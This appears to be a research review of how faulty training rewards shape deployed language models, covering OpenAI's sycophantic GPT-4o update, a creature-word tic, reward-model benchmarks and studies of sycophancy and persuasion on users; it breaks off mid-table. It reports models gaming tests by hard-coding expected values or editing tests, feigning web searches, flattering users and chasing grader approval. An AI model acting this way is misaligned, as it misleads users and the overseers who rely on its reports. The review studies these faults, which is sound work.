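Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style. The same kind of training raised the gap in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect can vary greatly between models.

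None of the o3 checkpoints is the model that OpenAI released, and safety training might reduce the tendency or merely hide it. The grader in the documents was also an automated code checker, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to do what a reward model trained on human choices would score highly. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they mentioned honesty so much.

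Even so, the result complicates the premise that training passes on a reward model's valuation. A reward-seeking model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and its behaviour could change if it believed the grader's standards had changed or that nothing was scoring it. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

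## What happened when faulty rewards reached ChatGPT?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two faults in ChatGPT that it had traced to rewards used in training. One made the assistant flatter users, and the other made it talk about goblins. Outside researchers can't examine these commercial systems, so OpenAI's accounts are unusually direct evidence that a reward's errors can pass into deployed models, though nobody outside the company can fully check its diagnoses.

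### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about flattery. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

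OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using rewards from several sources for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

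OpenAI did not publish the weights of its rewards, but made-up numbers show how a second reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and the ratings reward scores it 1 point above. If the ratings reward has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer's overall lead is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

At 40% of the weight, its lead becomes

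0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = +0.1

With β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of flattery are about 7.4 times lower than the starting model's in the first case and about 2.7 times higher in the second. The main reward penalises flattery equally in both cases, but in the second the ratings reward outweighs that penalty.

The ratings reward was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings reward, which would have been the clearest test. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries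 likewise report that the teams who examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published specification for its models discourages it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

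OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving new versions to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The version it released, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

These trials were poorly suited to finding the fault because they measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If users overrate flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments had a similar limitation.

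Testers who talked to the model came closer to finding the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff try each new model in what it calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to employees, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

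The disagreement affects what would have prevented the release. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if nobody had recognised the sycophancy, but mainly needed to listen to the tone team if that team had recognised it. OpenAI acknowledges that it released the update despite the testers' doubts because trial users liked it, and says this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and user trials override the vibe checks, in a blog post that shares its title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, with OpenAI's account.

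### The rollback and its limits

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a badly weighted reward could affect a great many people in less than a week.

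OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release checks
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- consider letting volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first explanation, OpenAI had also said it was changing its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. That may be a better proxy for human values than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures what users like.

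The rollback removed only the worst of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic too, but the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. When one update changes several behaviours, a company may be unable to remove a fault without also losing an improvement.

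GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and many users disliked the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and that in October Altman promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. That month the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to reward answers that please people.

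### A reward for being nerdy

The second fault was much less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces it to at least GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users had complained that this model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, but there was a larger one after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

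Most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who avoids taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By these figures, goblins came up about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

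The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

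This is stronger evidence than OpenAI gave for the flattery, because it compares scores on the same task and identifies a particular reward. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Even if it didn't, the word could still spread through the mechanism that Soubki and colleagues describe. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a network trained on people's choices or from a language model with written instructions.

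### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but its staff found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. If mentions tripled in Nerdy answers, for example, they also roughly tripled elsewhere, though from a much lower level. All the personalities use the same underlying network, so training one can change the others.

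The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later training. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers went into the fine-tuning data, and training on them made the next model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

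GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4 wasn't using its Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause of these mentions. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from reinforcement learning, so this case can't be used to measure the effect of either.

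It gives a likely example of a reward influencing a commercial model through its fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini with and without reinforcement learning would not have detected this kind of influence.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how habits spread between personalities in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned copies of each model on answers containing the word "Goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. The habit stayed largely contained when trained under some prompts, but it spread widely when trained under "You are a helpful assistant".

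The researchers repeated this with sycophancy, reward hacking and short reasoning, using 15 prompts for each behaviour. To predict how far a behaviour would spread, they compared each model's internal activity under the training prompt with its activity under no added prompt. The more the two differed, the better the behaviour stayed contained, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

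When the model learned the goblin habit under a playful prompt, the habit stayed fairly well confined to that prompt. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher there than the average under the other prompts. This gap fell to 51.3 points when the researchers first taught the model to answer under the playful prompt much as it would without one. For sycophancy, the same earlier training reduced the gap from 26.0 points to 5.6. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, which could have similar effects. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a very strong version of the habit, so they offer a possible explanation of OpenAI's case rather than a reconstruction of it.

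### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people spotted this instruction before OpenAI published its explanation, and suggests that the attention prompted the company to explain.

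Mentions of goblins are easier to filter out than most faults because a program can search for the word. No single word identifies flattery or a slight political leaning.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain a habit during training instead, by adding a KL penalty for changing how the model behaves under a reference personality. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. A developer would still have to decide which behaviour to protect before knowing what might go wrong.

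### Faults that are harder to notice

The flattery distorted ChatGPT's judgement of users' ideas and plans, which could affect what people did next. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. The mentions of goblins were mostly a matter of style, but they persisted for at least five months and were still increasing in GPT-5.5.

Both faults were easier to notice than many of the biases found in open reward models. The flattery was sudden and extreme, and goblins are odd enough to stand out in a single answer. If ChatGPT became slightly more favourable to labour unions, or slightly too confident when it was wrong, few users would have reason to complain, because each sees only a tiny share of its answers. The correction of these two faults is therefore little evidence of how many others remain.

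Anthropic disclosed a comparable fault in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Instead of solving the general problem, it might write code that returned the values a test expected, or change the test itself. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed it because it was rare and usually followed several failed attempts, but automated monitoring found it in records from training. Anthropic reduced the problem before release but did not eliminate it. The case is evidence that faulty rewards affect released models, but we can learn less from it about human preferences, because this reward presumably depended on passing tests.

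OpenAI has also reported a fault that became more common after it first appeared. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that reached ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In samples of real conversations, the rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Even at the higher rate, an ordinary user might never encounter it.

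Outsiders who notice a change in ChatGPT usually can't trace its cause. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model seemed very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, and OpenAI has not traced the behavior to a reward. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes ChatGPT swearing unprompted. Its writer found other users who had seen the same thing and connected it with a recent update to OpenAI's published guidelines, but could not tell whether the company had intended the change.

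## Do these trained tendencies change what users think and do?

ChatGPT's users have encountered behaviour trained with faulty rewards, but people can ignore a flattering answer. In experiments, talking to an agreeable or persuasive assistant for a few minutes changes people's judgements on average. There is less evidence on how long these changes last, and in most of the experiments researchers set the assistant's behaviour with instructions instead of changing the reward used to train it.

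### How many people use these assistants

OpenAI's Adam Fry said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the research firm Sacra. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to Business Standard's *Google revenue misses estimates despite 25% growth; Alphabet shares fall* (2026). That count is probably monthly, because Google's July figure of 950 million was monthly, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2025 that Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*.

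These figures add up to about 3.2 billion, but that isn't the number of distinct users. The total mixes monthly and weekly counts, and a weekly count usually misses someone who opens an assistant once a month. It also counts someone twice if they use ChatGPT at work and Meta AI in a family chat. This overlap is probably large, because people use Meta AI most often inside WhatsApp, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, and many of them may use a different assistant for other purposes.

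So assistants have more than a billion users. They may well have two billion or more, but these figures can't establish that. Zuckerberg expects Muse, Meta's new personal agent, to serve "billions of people" eventually, but Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* puts the number of people with Muse accounts at a little over 10 million, all in the United States and Canada.

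A small number of models serve these users. When ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users, OpenAI was making a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for everyone on its Free and Go plans, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. If many people take advice from the same model, their errors are correlated. Suppose that n people each get advice whose error averages zero and has standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average error is

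s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average error of a million people has a standard deviation of s/1000. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, that figure is 0.32s, and adding more people hardly reduces it.

A political slant or a preference for confident wording would push most users in the same direction, while sycophancy pushes each user in the direction they already lean. Two sisters quarrelling over an inheritance could each ask the same model and each be told she is right. Their average opinion might not change, but they would be less likely to settle.

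### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models took the user's side, then ran three experiments on how this affects people. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The researchers counted how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out answers that took no clear position. They used three collections of prompts:

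- On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the action 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

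The paper summarises this as 49% more endorsement than people gave. The figure appears to be in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. That rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted the main findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, and a close friend might be more loyal or more frank.

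These rates may also be out of date. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and OpenAI has since described GPT-5.6 Sol as more likely to correct users when agreeing would mislead them.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they were, how willing they were to repair the relationship (by apologising, for example), and what they thought of the AI. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

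| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, adviser's label varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

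When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warm, human tone nor being told that the answer came from a person changed participants' judgement of the quarrel. Participants trusted the answer less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

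People also seem bad at noticing this kind of bias. Participants rated the sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). This may be partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and often expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language.

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which were the most realistic test. Nobody knew who was in the wrong in those quarrels, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. All the participants lived in the United States.

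The experiment's main weakness is that participants heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

### Three weeks of agreement

In later experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from their critical AI changing people's minds. However, Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. If they are right,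 a neutral AI is already slightly sycophantic, and comparing against it hides part of the effect.

The largest of these experiments lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Three groups talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over 12 sessions, and a fourth group used no AI. The researchers chose topics where approval might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

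On a seven-point scale, people in the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer than those in the neutral group to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. If satisfaction in the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

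The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, showed as much intellectual humility, and felt no more certain of their views. The drop in satisfaction seems to come from comparing friends with the AI, which made people feel nearly as well understood as their friends did. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the drop needs to be replicated.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

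In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the models' training and measured the effect on their answers. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

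The warm models made more errors on all four tests: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap rose to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked whether the moon landings were real. The original model answered yes, while the warm one answered that there were many differing opinions.

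Fine-tuning doesn't cause these errors in general. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these cold versions were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

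This experiment had no human participants and used no reward model, but it is relevant to users because raters may reward warmth. A developer who trains a model for a friendlier tone might also make it agree more with false beliefs, much as Gaebler and colleagues got more harmful answers by rewarding helpfulness. Commercial training is more elaborate, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect.

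### Political opinions

Assistants can also change opinions on public questions. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These writers were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and to favor it in a survey afterwards. This resembles the effect of an unnoticed bias in a reward model, because the writers had turned to the assistant for help with wording and were exposed to its opinions as they wrote.

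Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured deliberate persuasion on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 models tried to persuade them on 707 political issues in conversations that typically lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

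The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points on average. An August 2024 version of the same size moved them by 8.6 points. The two versions differed only in how OpenAI trained them after pretraining, so choices in that training can change how much a model influences people. The experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI's reward models caused the difference.

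In a follow-up one month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. This is the best evidence that such effects can last beyond the conversation, though a month is short compared with the years over which people form political views.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. With open models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 points. The effect of the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, rose from about 6 points to 9. With commercial models, the gain averaged 0.6 points, possibly because their replies at each turn were too similar for the choice to matter.

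This experiment is direct evidence that a reward model's scores can affect what people believe. But it used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and a reward model built to persuade. An ordinary reward model with a slight political leaning would presumably have a much smaller effect.

The most effective strategy was to give many facts, or claims that looked like facts. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The top Skywork reward model also gives higher scores to answers with specific details, even invented ones. A developer could therefore unintentionally reward a persuasive style.

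Newer models may be even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was again instructed to persuade. An assistant asked to explain a tax proposal has no such instruction, so these results show that models can change opinions but probably overstate how much they do so in everyday use.

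### Do shared assistants make people more alike?

An assistant that offers everyone similar suggestions could make people's writing and ideas more alike. Zhang and colleagues found that even different models tend to express much the same values. Whether people's writing and ideas become more alike depends on how much of what an assistant suggests they adopt.

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that a person with view v ends up expressing

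(1 − w) · v + w · a

where a is the assistant's view and w is the weight the person gives it. If everyone uses the same assistant and w is 0.2, the spread of expressed views, measured by the standard deviation, shrinks by 20%. The average also moves a fifth of the way towards the assistant's view. If people choose assistants with different slants, each group of users becomes more alike, but the groups may move apart. A sycophantic assistant sets a equal to v, so it produces no convergence at all.

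The results from Jakesch and colleagues fit the first case, since people with the same assistant moved in the same direction. But a shift in the average doesn't prove that variety has shrunk. To show that, researchers have to compare how widely people's posts or ideas vary with and without the assistant. A shared style also wouldn't prove shared opinions, because two people can use the same phrases to argue opposite sides.

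### What users bring to the conversation

The UK's AI Security Institute found that the way users phrase a message, including how certain they sound, affects how sycophantic the reply is. Someone who writes "I'm sure my boss is trying to push me out" may get more agreement than someone who asks what else might explain the boss's behaviour.

Users may also differ in how strongly an assistant affects them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who initially trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing, became more emotionally dependent on it. But in the three-week study of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with more initial trust in AI advice, or weaker social ties, were not noticeably more affected.

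Experiments also remove some of the defences people have in ordinary life. Participants in the three-week study had to exchange at least seven messages per session, while an ordinary user can close the chat after one bad answer or ask a friend instead. However, the AI in that study kept no memory between conversations. A commercial assistant that stores details about a user's marriage and job might have more influence.

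### How users' preferences return to training

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, then choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

If developers train on such choices, a moderate preference can grow. Suppose a model starts out giving the three kinds of answer equally often, and the people who rejected the sycophantic AI split evenly between the other two. A reward model fitted to their choices would score sycophantic answers higher than each of the others by

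ln(54.6 / 22.7) = 0.88

At β = 1, the best policy would give sycophantic answers 55% of the time. If the developer then collected new ratings, got the same result, and trained again from the new model, the share would rise to 74%, and a third round would raise it to 87%. If the scores stay the same, k rounds of training at β have the same effect as one round at β/k. So each update could look modest even as the total change became large.

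OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 probably had this effect. Meng's letter calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more agreeable. They also point out a commercial incentive, since their participants were about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic AI. But they did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so their experiments support only the first half of the loop.

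Several things can interrupt it. Users may like flattery less as it increases, and many ChatGPT users complained when it became obvious. Developers can also give more weight to accuracy, or penalise agreement with false beliefs. Offering a less agreeable option may not help much, because most people in the choice experiment still picked the sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives.

Collecting ratings later may not help either. Throughout the three-week study, people who talked with the sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs, and they felt increasingly well understood by it. The drop in satisfaction appeared only in participants' answers about their time with other people, which ratings of the assistant's answers do not measure.

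## How can a reward model be assessed before and after it is used?

Developers can test a reward model by itself, test a policy trained against it, and monitor that policy once people are using it. Most published results come from the first kind of test, which takes few resources because it needs only the reward model and a set of answers.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Reward models are usually tested on comparisons they did not see in training. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used set of such comparisons, created partly to find out which values reward models contain. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

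*RewardBench 2* is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading reward models scored roughly 20 points lower on it than on the original. The table shows the benchmark's six parts and the scores of the paper's highest-ranked reward model, a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

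| Part | Prompts | What the right answer does | Top score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or helps, as the request requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | stays on the question | 98.4 |
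| Ties | 102 | is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

The overall score, 84.1, is the plain average of the six parts, so a question in the smaller ties part counts almost five times as much as one in the focus part. The ties questions are relevant to values because they can expose arbitrary preferences. When the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, a good reward model should score the answers "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above "brown".

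That Skywork model also had the highest score of the ordinary reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026). Judges that use written criteria have different strengths from Skywork's, which an overall score can hide. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), one such judge scored higher than Skywork on precise instructions (81.9 to 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7).

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores substance above style, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the wrong answer is the more polished one. According to figures collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters got 88.9% of the easy comparisons right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The newer model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 86.5% of the hard ones right, and a version trained on 40 million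 comparisons got 93.5%, so formatting misled these newer models much less often.

High accuracy is still weak evidence of a reward model's values. *RewardBench 2* takes a deliberately cautious approach to safety questions on which users might disagree. This makes the answer key more reliable, but a test that avoids contested questions can't measure which way a reward model leans on them.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, converted existing datasets on safety, morality and stereotypes into comparisons, and looked at how 24 models' results related to their scores on the original RewardBench. Models with higher RewardBench scores also tended to do better on safety and ethics questions that had an agreed answer (a correlation of 0.80). They tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often, but avoided gender stereotypes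 somewhat less often (−0.37).

### Does a higher score mean a better policy?

Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, and benchmark accuracy predicts this well when the reward model is used to choose among a language model's answers. *RewardBench 2* tested this with 113 reward models. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

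Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The same researchers trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies that performed similarly, roughly matching the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same preference data. The exceptions were reward models that were built on a different base model or trained on different kinds of prompts, which produced much worse policies.

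*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that how easily a policy could exploit a reward model mattered more than the reward model's benchmark score. In that study, a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept answer length much more stable.

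For judges that explain their choices, it helps to check the explanations as well. A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, and a policy trained on its judgements will learn that reason. *R-Align* (2026) compared several such judges with similar accuracy on one dataset, between 73% and 76%. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on their judgements. A measure that also considered whether the judge's reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95.

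Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain another part of the gap. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model ranks answers A, B and C correctly, with scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0. Its accuracy is perfect, but if the policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C, the only difference that matters for training is the 0.01 between A and B. At β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of A over B are only e^0.1, or about 1.1, times what they were before training.

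The relevant measure is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy actually gives:

variance = average of (score − average score)²

Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (variance)^(1/3)

If the variance of the reward scores for a policy's answers falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit on training time rises by a factor of 10. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for every policy.

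They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. They also made a reward that kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together. The table shows two of the five trained models, along with the squeezed reward and the true reward, all adjusted to a common scale.

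| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
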